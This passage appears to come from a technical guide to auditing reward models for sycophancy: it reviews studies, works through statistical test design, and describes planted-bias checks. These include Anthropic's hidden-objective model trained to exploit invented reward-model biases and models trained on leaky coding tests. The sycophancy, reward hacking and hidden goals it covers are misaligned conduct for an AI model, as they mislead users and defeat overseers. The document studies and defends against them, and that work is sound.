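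*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) controls an error rate for part of its search. It looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to a text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short programs, such as a check for the word "never". The researchers then test every combination of pattern and label on one part of the data, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and repeat the significant tests on another part. This use of the procedure is sound because the list of patterns is complete before anyone looks at a label.

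To find out whether a trained network uses a pattern found in the data, Ravuru and Srivastava edit texts to remove the pattern and run a t-test on the change in the network's predictions. They test each pattern at a fixed significance level and also require a minimum effect, but describe no correction for testing multiple patterns at this stage. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. In a sentiment task, the method found patterns in the data but none that the network used, a useful negative result because it shows that the method does not confirm every pattern it tests.

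Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first part of the method to RewardBench2, a collection of answers for testing reward models. They did not run the editing stage on it, so the patterns they found describe the preference data and not any reward model. An auditor could complete the method by removing each pattern from new answers, scoring both versions with a reward model, and applying Holm's procedure to the p-values.

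## What is the evidence that reward models reward sycophancy?

Several studies have found reward models that score an answer higher because it agrees with a user who is wrong. None shows that reward models in general do this on average, and the size of the effect varies greatly between models and question types. Nearly all were designed to test sycophancy, so selection effects are a smaller problem here than in an open-ended search. The harder problems are that the studies estimate different target quantities, and that answers that agree with the user usually differ in other ways from answers that correct them.

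### Sycophancy in human choices

Much of the interest in the subject goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used about 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, authoritative and empathetic they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these comparisons, so the target quantity is each feature's weight given the other 22.

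The regression was Bayesian, so it combined the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before anyone sees the data. The prior was a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which treats positive and negative effects as equally likely and pulls weak ones towards zero. The most probable set of weights given this prior and the data is a lasso solution. Sharma and colleagues reported 95% credible intervals, which contain the true weight with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right. These intervals keep the shrinkage that the debiased lasso corrects for, so they need not contain the true weight in 95% of repeated samples.

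Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of human choices. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The intervals don't explicitly correct for testing 23 features, but chance is unlikely to explain the result for matching beliefs. If the two answers differ on a feature in half the pairs, 15,000 pairs give its weight a standard error of about 0.023, and a Bonferroni correction for 23 tests would require a weight of about 0.07 for significance. With a weight that small, the answer favored by the feature would win 52% of comparisons, all else equal. The regression predicted about 71% of held-out choices, which would hardly be possible if its strongest features were that weak.

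The feature's rank is less certain than its sign. The claim that it was among the strongest of 23 features could only be made after seeing the results. The feature also combines two original ones, for beliefs that the user stated and beliefs that the user only implied, because the regression had trouble separating their weights.

GPT-4's labels are a larger concern. Users are often right, so an answer that matches their beliefs is more likely to be true. If GPT-4 sometimes misjudges which answer is more truthful, the weight on matching beliefs will include part of the effect of truth, as the weight on length did in the example of the inaccurate grader. The people who chose between the answers had also written the prompts, so they may have preferred answers that matched their own opinions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that having people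 judge answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic reward models than having other people judge them.

A reward model trained on such data may not share the annotators' preference on average. Shapira and colleagues show that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60=-0.09$, so the reward model gives agreeing answers a slightly lower average score.

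Bharadwaj and colleagues directly compared people with reward models on five properties chosen in advance, one of which was sycophancy. On their controlled pairs, reward models preferred the version with more of the property over 60% of the time and disagreed with people about 40% of the time. Both figures, and the earlier correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, are averages over the five properties. The average correlation would still be +0.36 if sycophancy's were −0.2 and the other four were each +0.5. The averages are good evidence that reward models overvalue some surface properties, but they cannot establish that sycophancy is one of them.

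### Corrections with and without an explanation

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had built for its language model Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared how it scored truthful corrections and a convincing answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

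The sycophantic answer agrees with the user in both comparisons, so the large difference between them must come from the explanation. If the test had used only bare corrections, much of the preference for fuller answers would have looked like a preference for agreement. Even in the second, fairer comparison, this reward model sometimes favoured a false answer over a good correction. Both figures are win rates between answers written to differ in several ways, so neither measures the causal effect of agreement alone.

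### A positive gap on a third of prompts

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on a much larger scale. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the assistant's first answer and ask whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The target quantity for each prompt is a difference in mean score:

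$$\Delta(x)=\bar r_{\text{agree}}(x)-\bar r_{\text{correct}}(x).$$

The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that reward models encourage errors on a substantial share of questions that contain a misconception.

On the other 60–70% of prompts, the correcting answers scored higher on average. If agreement had no effect on a reward model's scores and the estimates had only symmetric noise, the agreeing answers would score higher on about half the prompts. They did so on only 30–40%, which suggests that these reward models more often score correction above agreement.

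The share also does not determine the sign of the average gap. If the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest, the average is −0.48. If it is +3 on 35% and −0.5 on the rest, the average is +0.73. This result therefore supports the claim that the reward model favours agreement on a third of these prompts, but not the claim that it favours agreement on average.

Some of the positive gaps will be noise. With 64 answers in each group, the standard error of a gap is 0.18 times the standard deviation of scores within a group, so a true gap of −0.07 standard deviations on every prompt would produce positive estimates on 35% of them. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap, sampled new answers to them from a different language model, and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user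 on prompts with a positive gap, and less likely on prompts with a negative gap. If the signs were only noise, they would not have predicted this difference.

The test covered thousands of prompts but did not give an error rate for each one. This does not matter for the overall share, but an auditor publishing a list of prompts on which a model rewards agreement should test each gap and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

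The gaps exist, but it is less clear what they mean. One instruction told the language model to support the user and never admit that the user might be wrong, while the other told it to recheck the facts. The resulting answers can differ in tone, confidence and length, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from style. Some of the prompts are also doubtful tests of sycophancy. In one published example, the user suggests that the assistant's favourite colour is blue, which is not a false belief. The list of prompt templates also includes 1,817 prompts in which the user's suggestion is correct, so the model would not be wrong to agree.

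### From a reward gap to a sycophantic language model

A positive average gap predicts that training will increase agreement only if the training is gentle. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree with the user before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. After ideal training with penalty $\beta$, the share that agrees is

$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

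Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1>m_0$. When $\beta$ is large, this condition is nearly the same as a positive gap in mean reward, but when $\beta$ is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate the averages.

Shapira and colleagues give an example of how the two can differ. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 5% of correcting answers score 10 and the rest score 0. The mean gap is +0.5 in favour of agreement. If half the answers agree before training, 50.4% agree afterwards with $\beta=10$, but only 0.2% do with $\beta=1$, because training shifts the model towards the rare corrections that score 10.

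Results from actual training are mixed. Shapira and colleagues compared one language model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. In an "Are you sure?" test by Lamparth and colleagues, a small Llama model abandoned 65% of its initially correct answers when the user pushed back. After training on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with no length penalty, it abandoned 58% (95% interval 52% to 64%), which gives no sign that the training increased sycophancy. But the training used general prompts, few of which may have involved a mistaken user, so the result is weak evidence about training on conversations full of misconceptions.

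### Giving in to a mistaken user

Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose among candidate answers to questions from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer, leaving the candidate answers unchanged. The target quantity is how often the reward model follows a wrong suggestion on a question it had answered correctly. The model names below are shortened.

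| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Lowest and highest rate across datasets | Leaves its right answer when the user suggests that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 55–87% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 34–60% | 16% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 20–37% | 4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 27–76% | 0.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 12–51% | 11% |

This design avoids much of the confounding in the previous studies. In the published template, each answer is a short sentence that names one option, so agreeing answers are not systematically warmer or longer than correcting ones. The hypothesis was also fixed in advance. The 95% intervals for the overall rates extend less than one percentage point either way, so correcting for 20 combinations of model and dataset would not change the conclusions.

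Those intervals reflect only the sampling of questions within the four datasets, and the rates vary far more with the choice of dataset. Skywork-Llama-8B gave in on 12% of PlausibleQA questions and 51% of GSM8K questions, so its overall rate of 31% depends on the mix of datasets. Four of the five models gave in most often on GSM8K, and four gave in least often on PlausibleQA. A single rate for a reward model would therefore be a poor guide to how often it would give in on other kinds of question.

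The comparison with 0% is also too easy to pass, since a single changed answer would refute a true rate of zero. Any added text might change a close decision, and the filter makes such changes more likely because it keeps questions that a model answered correctly by luck. DeBERTa, for example, switched from its correct answer on 40% of questions even when the user had suggested that same answer. In the earlier length test, it chose the correct maths solution over an incorrect one only about half the time, so many of its correct answers were probably correct by chance.

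For the four newer models, instability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AllenAI-Llama-8B switched from its correct answer on 0.4% of questions when the user supported that answer, and on 58% when the user suggested a different one. The gap is smaller for the three Skywork models, at about 20 to 27 percentage points. These differences are a rough measure of the effect, because a correct suggestion also makes the model more likely to keep its answer. A neutral change to the prompt would be a better baseline.

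A reward model that follows a user's suggestion may be favouring sycophancy or treating the suggestion as evidence. Fein and colleagues also looked at questions that each model had first answered incorrectly. On MMLU, a correct suggestion moved AllenAI-Llama-8B to the right answer 83% of the time, while an incorrect suggestion moved it away from a right answer 50% of the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B's rates were 45% and 22%. Both models followed correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones on all four datasets, so the user's suggestions influenced their answers without entirely determining them.

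Agreement with wrong suggestions is hard to separate from agreement with right ones inside the networks. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction that represents agreement from Skywork-Qwen-8B, the model followed wrong suggestions on 16% of BigBench questions, down from 37%, but it also followed right suggestions only 17% of the time, down from 57%. On GSM8K, the same intervention increased how often AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions, from 76% to 89%. The direct evidence therefore supports the claim that reward models rely on agreement with the user, which counts as sycophancy when the user is wrong.

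### A positive weight in one model of three

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) estimated a weight on sycophancy while controlling for many other features. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them. Three language models each scored a set of answers on these criteria and ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution. A linear reward model then predicted each set of rankings from the scores.

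The fit used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. If $\phi(x,y)$ contains an answer's 89 scores, its reward is $\beta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, and the chance that it ranks first among the candidates $\mathcal Y$ is

$$P(y\text{ first})=\frac{e^{\beta^{\top}\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal Y}e^{\beta^{\top}\phi(x,y')}}.$$

The same formula applies to second place after removing the winner, and so on down the list.

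The grader scored sycophancy by comparing each answer with a new answer to the same request without the user's opinion, and judging whether the opinion had changed the assessment. This fits the meaning of sycophancy better than counting praise, since good work may deserve praise. A separate criterion covered answers that moved away from the user's opinion to appear independent.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet its fitted weight was positive for the rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The criterion was on the list before the fit, so the researchers did not invent it to explain Gemma's rankings. But they fitted 89 weights to each of three models, and a positive sign in one model is weak evidence for a general tendency. If each sign were a coin toss, at least one of the three would be positive 88% of the time.

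An auditor also needs a confidence interval to make a firm claim about Gemma from this result. The feedback prompts used to fit the weights came from only 100 poems and mathematical solutions, each with one version in which the user liked the work and one in which the user disliked it. The five answers to each version are not independent evidence, so the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts, which is possible because Gaebler and colleagues released the scores and rankings. The weight on sycophancy also depends on the other 88 criteria. Some of these overlap with sycophancy, such as giving excessively soft feedback, and errors in scoring one criterion can shift weight to another.

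A second experiment supports the validity of the sycophancy score more than it supports the sign of the score's weight. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty on sycophancy and on false independence to the reward, then trained the three language models on answers selected with the new reward. They measured how much higher each model rated the same text when the user liked it than when the user disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced this difference in all three models, including for arguments, a type of text absent from training. The score evidently captures something about deference to the user. The experiment does not test whether the original reward encouraged that deference, because a penalty could reduce deference whether or not it did.

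### Agreement and length

Studies that compare freely written answers share an easily measured confounder, which is length. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster. After controlling for the model and the prompt, endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This difference is nearly 16 standard errors from zero and would remain significant after any plausible correction for multiple testing.

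This involves no reward scores, but it shows how a reward model's treatment of length can hide or imitate sycophancy. Suppose a reward model adds 0.25 for endorsing the poster and 0.2 for every 100 characters. In a sample like this one, endorsing answers are shorter and so score 0.25 less for length, which makes the difference in mean score between endorsing and other answers zero. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores agreement. If another reward model ignored agreement and subtracted 0.2 for every 100 characters, the difference would be +0.25 and would look like sycophancy.

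Length could likewise have affected the reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured. In their published example about whether muscle turns into fat, the agreeing answer has 33 words and the correcting one has 44. This is only one pair, but if corrections were usually longer, a preference for length would make the measured gaps too negative. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between length and their DeBERTa reward model's scores on a general benchmark, and one of the three models that Shapira and colleagues tested has the same architecture. The results from Shapira and colleagues could therefore understate any preference for agreement in that model.

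The main danger is leaving length out of the regression, and separating agreement from length should not require many more answers. If half the answers endorse the poster and length has a standard deviation of 600 characters, the correlation between agreement and length is about −0.10, and including length widens the standard error for agreement by about 0.5%.

However, controlling for length changes the question, because a useful correction often has to explain what the user got wrong, which makes it longer. The auditor has to decide whether the lack of an explanation in an agreeing response counts as part of the effect of agreement. This choice can matter a great deal, since adding an explanation in the Claude 2 test was enough to reverse the reward model's usual preference.

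The link with length also depends on how the auditor measures agreement. When Lamparth and colleagues had the same language models give a separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster, the answers that sided with the poster were only 15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. A correction for length based on one measure may therefore be wrong for the other. It is also unclear whether the link exists outside personal conflicts.

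Penalizing length in the reward did not clearly change sycophancy during training. With the stronger of two length penalties, the small Llama model abandoned 60% of its initially correct answers under pressure, compared with 58% without a penalty. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to +10 percentage points, which rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

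### What is established, and for which models

The strongest evidence concerns short factual answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B and the three Skywork models often stop preferring a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and changes in wording alone are unlikely to explain this. The rate varies so much between datasets that any claim about it has to specify the type of question. The evidence is weaker for DeBERTa because its choices were unstable even when the user was right.

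There is good evidence that the three reward models Shapira and colleagues tested score agreeing answers above correcting ones on some prompts where the user is mistaken. On most of the prompts tested, the average correction scored higher, and it is unclear how much of the score difference comes from agreement itself. The Claude 2 reward model sometimes preferred a convincing false answer even to a correction with an explanation. Of the three fitted linear reward models, only the one based on Gemma's rankings had a positive weight on sycophancy, and a confidence interval is needed to tell whether that weight is really positive.

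These results mostly concern agreement about facts. They provide little evidence on whether reward models favour other behaviour that people call sycophancy, such as praise for poor work, emotional validation or approval of bad decisions. They come mainly from open reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how the reward models used for current commercial systems behave.

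## How should an auditor design a test for sycophancy?

The auditor should choose the quantity the claim is about, write texts that isolate it, and decide on the analysis before scoring the main sample. The design below tests whether a reward model's preference for a false answer grows when the user believes that answer. The worked example uses invented scores.

### The same two answers, with and without the user's belief

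An auditor can test for sycophancy with a question such as whether muscle turns into fat when someone stops exercising. The auditor writes two answers of the same length and politeness, one saying that it does and the other that it doesn't, and each gives one reason. The reward model scores both answers with the question alone, then scores them again after the user adds "I think the answer is yes."

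For question $i$, let $a_i$ be the false answer, $c_i$ the correction, $x_i$ the bare question and $x_i'$ the version with the user's belief. The effect of the belief is

$$S_i=\underbrace{\big[r(x_i',a_i)-r(x_i',c_i)\big]}_{\text{gap with the belief}}-\underbrace{\big[r(x_i,a_i)-r(x_i,c_i)\big]}_{\text{gap without the belief}}.$$

The target quantity $\theta$ is the average of $S_i$ over a named population of questions. Each bracket compares two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary shift in each prompt's scores cancels.

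Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap between the false and correct answers when the prompt stated the user's belief. This gap alone cannot separate sycophancy from ignorance, because a reward model that has learned a misconception will favour the false answer whatever the user believes. Subtracting the gap measured without the belief in the prompt removes that preference.

| What the user says | Score of false answer | Score of correction | Gap |
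|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.4 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| "My brother thinks the answer is yes." | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| "I think the answer is yes." | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The user's belief cuts the correction's lead from 1.5 to 0.3, an effect of 1.2. The belief matters here, but the correction still scores higher. To claim that a reward model prefers agreement to correctness on average, the auditor has to show both that the average effect is above zero and that the agreeing response scores higher on average than the correction when the belief is present. Each test can use the 5% level, for the reason given earlier for latents and their names.

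The test includes a brother who holds the same belief as the user because a person's belief is also evidence that a claim is true. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy in language models, similarly compares a belief held by the user with the same belief held by an unspecified third party. In the table, the effect is 0.6 when the brother holds the belief and 1.2 when the user does, so only the difference of 0.6 depends on the belief being the user's own.

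Scoring the same two answers after both prompts also removes the effect of some differences in style. If one answer is slightly warmer and the reward model adds a fixed amount for warmth, that amount appears in both score gaps and cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. It does not cancel if the model gives warmth more weight once the user has expressed an opinion, so the answers still have to match in length and tone.

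Adjusting for length afterwards is a poor substitute for holding it fixed from the start. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, did not control for length. The correlation between answer length and sycophancy score was 0.18 overall, 0.55 when the user invoked authority, and −0.16 when the user wanted validation. These results don't show whether the judges scored answers higher for being longer or whether flattery takes more words. The paper recommends holding length fixed by design.

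Both answers have to make sense after both prompts, so neither can open with a phrase like "You're right". The test therefore measures agreement in substance. An auditor who wants to know whether such phrases raise the score by themselves needs a separate test.

### Choosing the questions and the user's wording

SycophancyEval, the public dataset that Shapira and colleagues used, contains 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, each in neutral versions and versions where the user states a belief. After removing questions with no factual answer, an auditor could use it for most of the design above. But users who state a belief in these prompts always sound hesitant, adding "but I'm really not sure". The results would therefore apply to hesitant users asking factual questions, and would be weak evidence about users who are certain or who want praise for a bad poem.

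The auditor could broaden the claim by writing six wordings that range from hesitant to certain and assigning one to each question at random. The auditor should report the results for each wording separately. Adding questions makes the average over these six wordings more precise, but it doesn't show how the reward model would respond to a seventh.

### How many questions?

The sample size depends on the smallest effect that matters, which the auditor should set in points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a shift of 0.2 points moves two evenly matched answers from a 50% chance of winning each to 55% and 45%. Suppose the auditor decides that anything smaller is unimportant. A pilot on separate questions then finds that $S_i$ has a standard deviation of 2, so the smallest important effect is 0.1 standard deviations. The required number of questions is

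$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2^2}{0.2^2}=784.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from 80% power. Raising the power to 90% requires about 1,050 questions, and halving the smallest effect the test is designed to detect quadruples the number needed.

If sycophancy is one of 200 attributes in the audit, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of questions needed to about 2,030. SycophancyEval has only 1,817, so the auditor would have to write more or accept lower power.

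### Why extra answers do not multiply the sample

It is tempting to write ten pairs of answers to each question and count 7,840 observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this fails by dividing the variance into two parts. Applied here, with $K$ pairs of answers per question, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\Big),$$

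where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect between questions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between pairs of answers to one question. Writing more answers shrinks only the second part.

Suppose $\omega^2$ is 3 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, which gives the standard deviation of 2. Using ten pairs per question reduces the number of questions needed from 784 to 608, and an unlimited number of pairs would reduce it only to 588. Scoring the same text again adds no information.

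Treating all 7,840 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.023, when the correct value is 0.063. A test at the nominal 5% level would then report an effect in 48% of audits of a reward model with no average effect. The auditor can avoid this by first averaging the pairs within each question, then computing the standard error from the 784 averages.

Questions can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. A sycophancy test with several questions about the same myth would have a similar problem, so the auditor should treat the myth as the unit of analysis.

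### Showing that a reward model is not sycophantic

To show that sycophancy has a negligible effect on reward, an auditor needs an equivalence test. A nonsignificant result is not enough, because a small study can miss even a large effect. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as a margin $m$ in either direction. The auditor rejects it if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.

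With 784 questions and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.071. The margin here is the smallest important effect, 0.2.

| Estimated effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Effect larger than the margin |
| 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.29 | Effect above zero, possibly too small to matter |
| 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.24 | Undecided |
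| 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.17 | No effect as large as the margin |

The estimates of 0.12 and 0.05 are both non-significant, but only 0.05 supports the claim that the reward model has no important sycophancy of this kind.

If the true effect is exactly zero, 784 questions give a 75% chance of passing the equivalence test, and about 856 give an 80% chance. If the true effect is 0.1, half the margin, the auditor needs about 2,470 questions for an 80% chance. An auditor who doesn't care whether the reward model penalizes agreement with the user can test only the upper limit, which requires about 620 questions for an 80% chance when the true effect is zero.

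A pass applies only to the conditions tested. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then measured how often it declined chances to expand its own resources or influence. With step-by-step reasoning on, the rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than in a version trained only on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. The first result alone would have looked like good evidence of no important change. Similarly, a reward model could pass a sycophancy test with hesitant users and fail with confident ones.

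### Correcting a language model's labels

An auditor who writes the answers by hand already knows their labels. For a more realistic test, the auditor may prefer answers produced by language models, but a person or a language model then has to label which answer in each pair endorses the user's belief. Paying people to label thousands of pairs is expensive, but a language model makes mistakes.

Suppose the wrong answer is labeled as sycophantic in 10% of pairs, and that these errors are independent of the scores. Each error flips the sign of that pair's effect, so a true average effect of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4. With 2,000 questions, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 40% of the time. A larger sample would lower that percentage, because the interval would narrow around 0.4.

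Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias with a small human-labelled sample. Let $u_i$ be the change in the first answer's advantage over the second when the user states the belief. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the first answer is the one that endorses the belief and −1 if the second is, so that $S_i=s_iu_i$, and let $\hat s_i$ be the language model's version of this label. With $n$ questions labelled by the language model and another $m$ labelled by both the language model and people, the estimate is

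$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat s_iu_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat s_j-s_j)\,u_j.$$

The second term subtracts an estimate of how far the language model's errors have moved the average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corresponding formula for a proportion is unbiased at any sample size, and the same argument applies to this average.

In the example, the 400 human-labelled questions alone would give a standard error of 0.10. Adding the 2,000 that the language model labelled lowers it to 0.08. The reduction is modest because each wrong label changes $S_i$ by twice its size, which makes the correction term noisy. Fewer labelling errors would make the reduction larger.

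The auditor has to choose the questions for human labelling at random. If people label only the pairs that look ambiguous, they will find a higher error rate than the full set has, and the formula will overcorrect. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label, and describes extensions for cases where they do. The labellers should not see the reward scores, and their instructions should explain how to label pairs in which both answers endorse the belief or neither does.

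Consistent labels can still be wrong. When Kaplan had a language model label 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched, but a model that misreads sarcasm will misread it both times. Kaplan therefore also compared the model's labels with those of two blind reviewers, although one of them was an AI assistant.

An auditor can also ask people which answer is better, which matters if the claim is that the reward model favours agreement more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected these judgements on 100 random pairs for each property they studied. A sample of 100 pairs gives a win rate to within about 10 percentage points, so it can detect only a large disagreement between the model and people.

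### Checks with known answers

Before the main test, the auditor should run the whole procedure where the right result is known.

One such check randomizes the labels so that the true effect is zero. For each question, the auditor flips a coin to decide which answer counts as the false one, then recomputes the average effect. If this is repeated 1,000 times, about 50 of the results should be significant at the 5% level. When a question has several pairs, one coin toss has to apply to all of them, because separate tosses would destroy the correlation within questions and hide the mistake that produced the 48% error rate above.

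A second check uses a belief that shouldn't matter. The user asks about muscle and fat but also says, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney." Neither answer mentions Australia, so the effect should pass the equivalence test. If it doesn't, any stated opinion may be changing the scores. The auditor can't assume that an irrelevant detail has no effect. Zang and colleagues point out that a reward model might do very well on clean data but poorly when the prompt contains irrelevant details.

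The audit should also find a bias that is really there. The simplest way to plant one is to add a bonus of known size to the scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a separate judge detects the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, the auditor would add $\alpha$ to an answer that endorses a belief the user has stated, and the estimated effect should rise by $\alpha$. If the analysis uses the same labels as the bonus, this is guaranteed by arithmetic and tests nothing. With human labels for the bonus and a language model's labels for the analysis, the check becomes informative. A rise of only $0.8\alpha$ would point to labelling errors in about 10% of pairs.

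Training a reward model on corrupted preferences is a harder and more realistic check. The auditor reverses the human choice in some training pairs so that the answer that agrees with the user wins, then tests whether the audit detects the resulting preference for agreement. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used reversed choices to simulate annotators who favour length or sycophancy, and tested several methods of finding the affected pairs. Every method detected the length bias more easily than the sycophancy bias, so an audit that detects a planted preference for length could miss sycophancy.

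Training several reward models with different shares of reversed pairs would show how strong the bias must be before the audit detects it. The auditor should compare them with a reward model trained in the same way but with no reversed pairs, because further training alone can change the scores.

### Anthropic's 52 planted biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a large test with known answers, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built at Anthropic. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained a language model on about 520,000 synthetic documents that describe the biases as real. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also began to exploit the other five. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model and its training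 data discovered its hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

The 52 biases were built into a simulated training reward, so they are not evidence about real reward models. Marks and colleagues report that real reward models penalise answers that exploit these biases. The list is still useful for checking an automated search. An auditor could run the search on a similar simulated reward and count how many planted biases it finds and how many biases it reports that were not planted.

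One of the biases favours answers in Chinese that compliment the user, which is close to sycophancy. If 2% of the prompts are in Chinese and the compliment adds 1 point on those prompts, the average effect over all prompts is only 0.02 points. The test with 784 questions would almost certainly miss it, and the auditor might conclude that no important effect exists. An auditor who suspects an effect in one language or topic has to name that group in the plan and sample it separately.

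*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model and data. The method pairs answers that exploit many of the biases with answers that exploit few. An auditor who trained a reward model on such pairs would know in advance which biases to expect. The researchers removed examples where any of five held-out biases was relevant, so those five could serve as attributes with no planted effect. The reward model would have to start from a language model that had not been trained on the synthetic documents.

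### Fixing the plan before scoring

Once these checks work on pilot questions, the auditor should publish a dated plan. It needs the following:

- the questions, the user's wordings and both sets of answers, or the exact procedure for producing them
- the labelling instructions and the rule for excluding pairs
- the main test, the unit of sampling, the smallest important effect and the sample size
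- any groups of questions that will have their own test, with the correction for multiple testing

An auditor who wants to look at the results early has to include that in the plan too, and can use e-values to control the error rate.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to keep planned and unplanned results apart. The study compared small coding models trained to pass test programs that sometimes accept wrong code with models trained on stricter tests. It labels every claim confirmatory if Zhang registered it before the relevant data existed, and exploratory otherwise. In the main confirmatory result, models trained on the leaky tests did almost as well on new tasks as those trained on the stricter tests. The difference was 0.20 percentage points, with an upper limit of 0.75, which is below the 1.5-point margin Zhang set before collecting any pilot data.

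In an exploratory result that looked more dramatic, the models trained on leaky tests did 1.6 points worse on new tasks with leaky tests. Zhang then checked 106 reasonable ways to define those tasks, and after adjusting for this choice, the p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.39. The difference had the opposite sign in a second family of models. A reader who saw only the first result, without being told it was exploratory, would have thought the evidence was much stronger.

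Zhang also published the parts of the plan that failed. Two early checks of the labels for wrong code did not pass, and Zhang replaced them with an audit of all 2,821 relevant programs in the first model family. The revised plan required any later check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels were sound. An auditor testing for sycophancy can easily overlook this requirement. For example, if a labeller must get at least 19 of 20 test cases right, one who is right 95% of the time would fail in about a quarter of attempts.

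### What to publish

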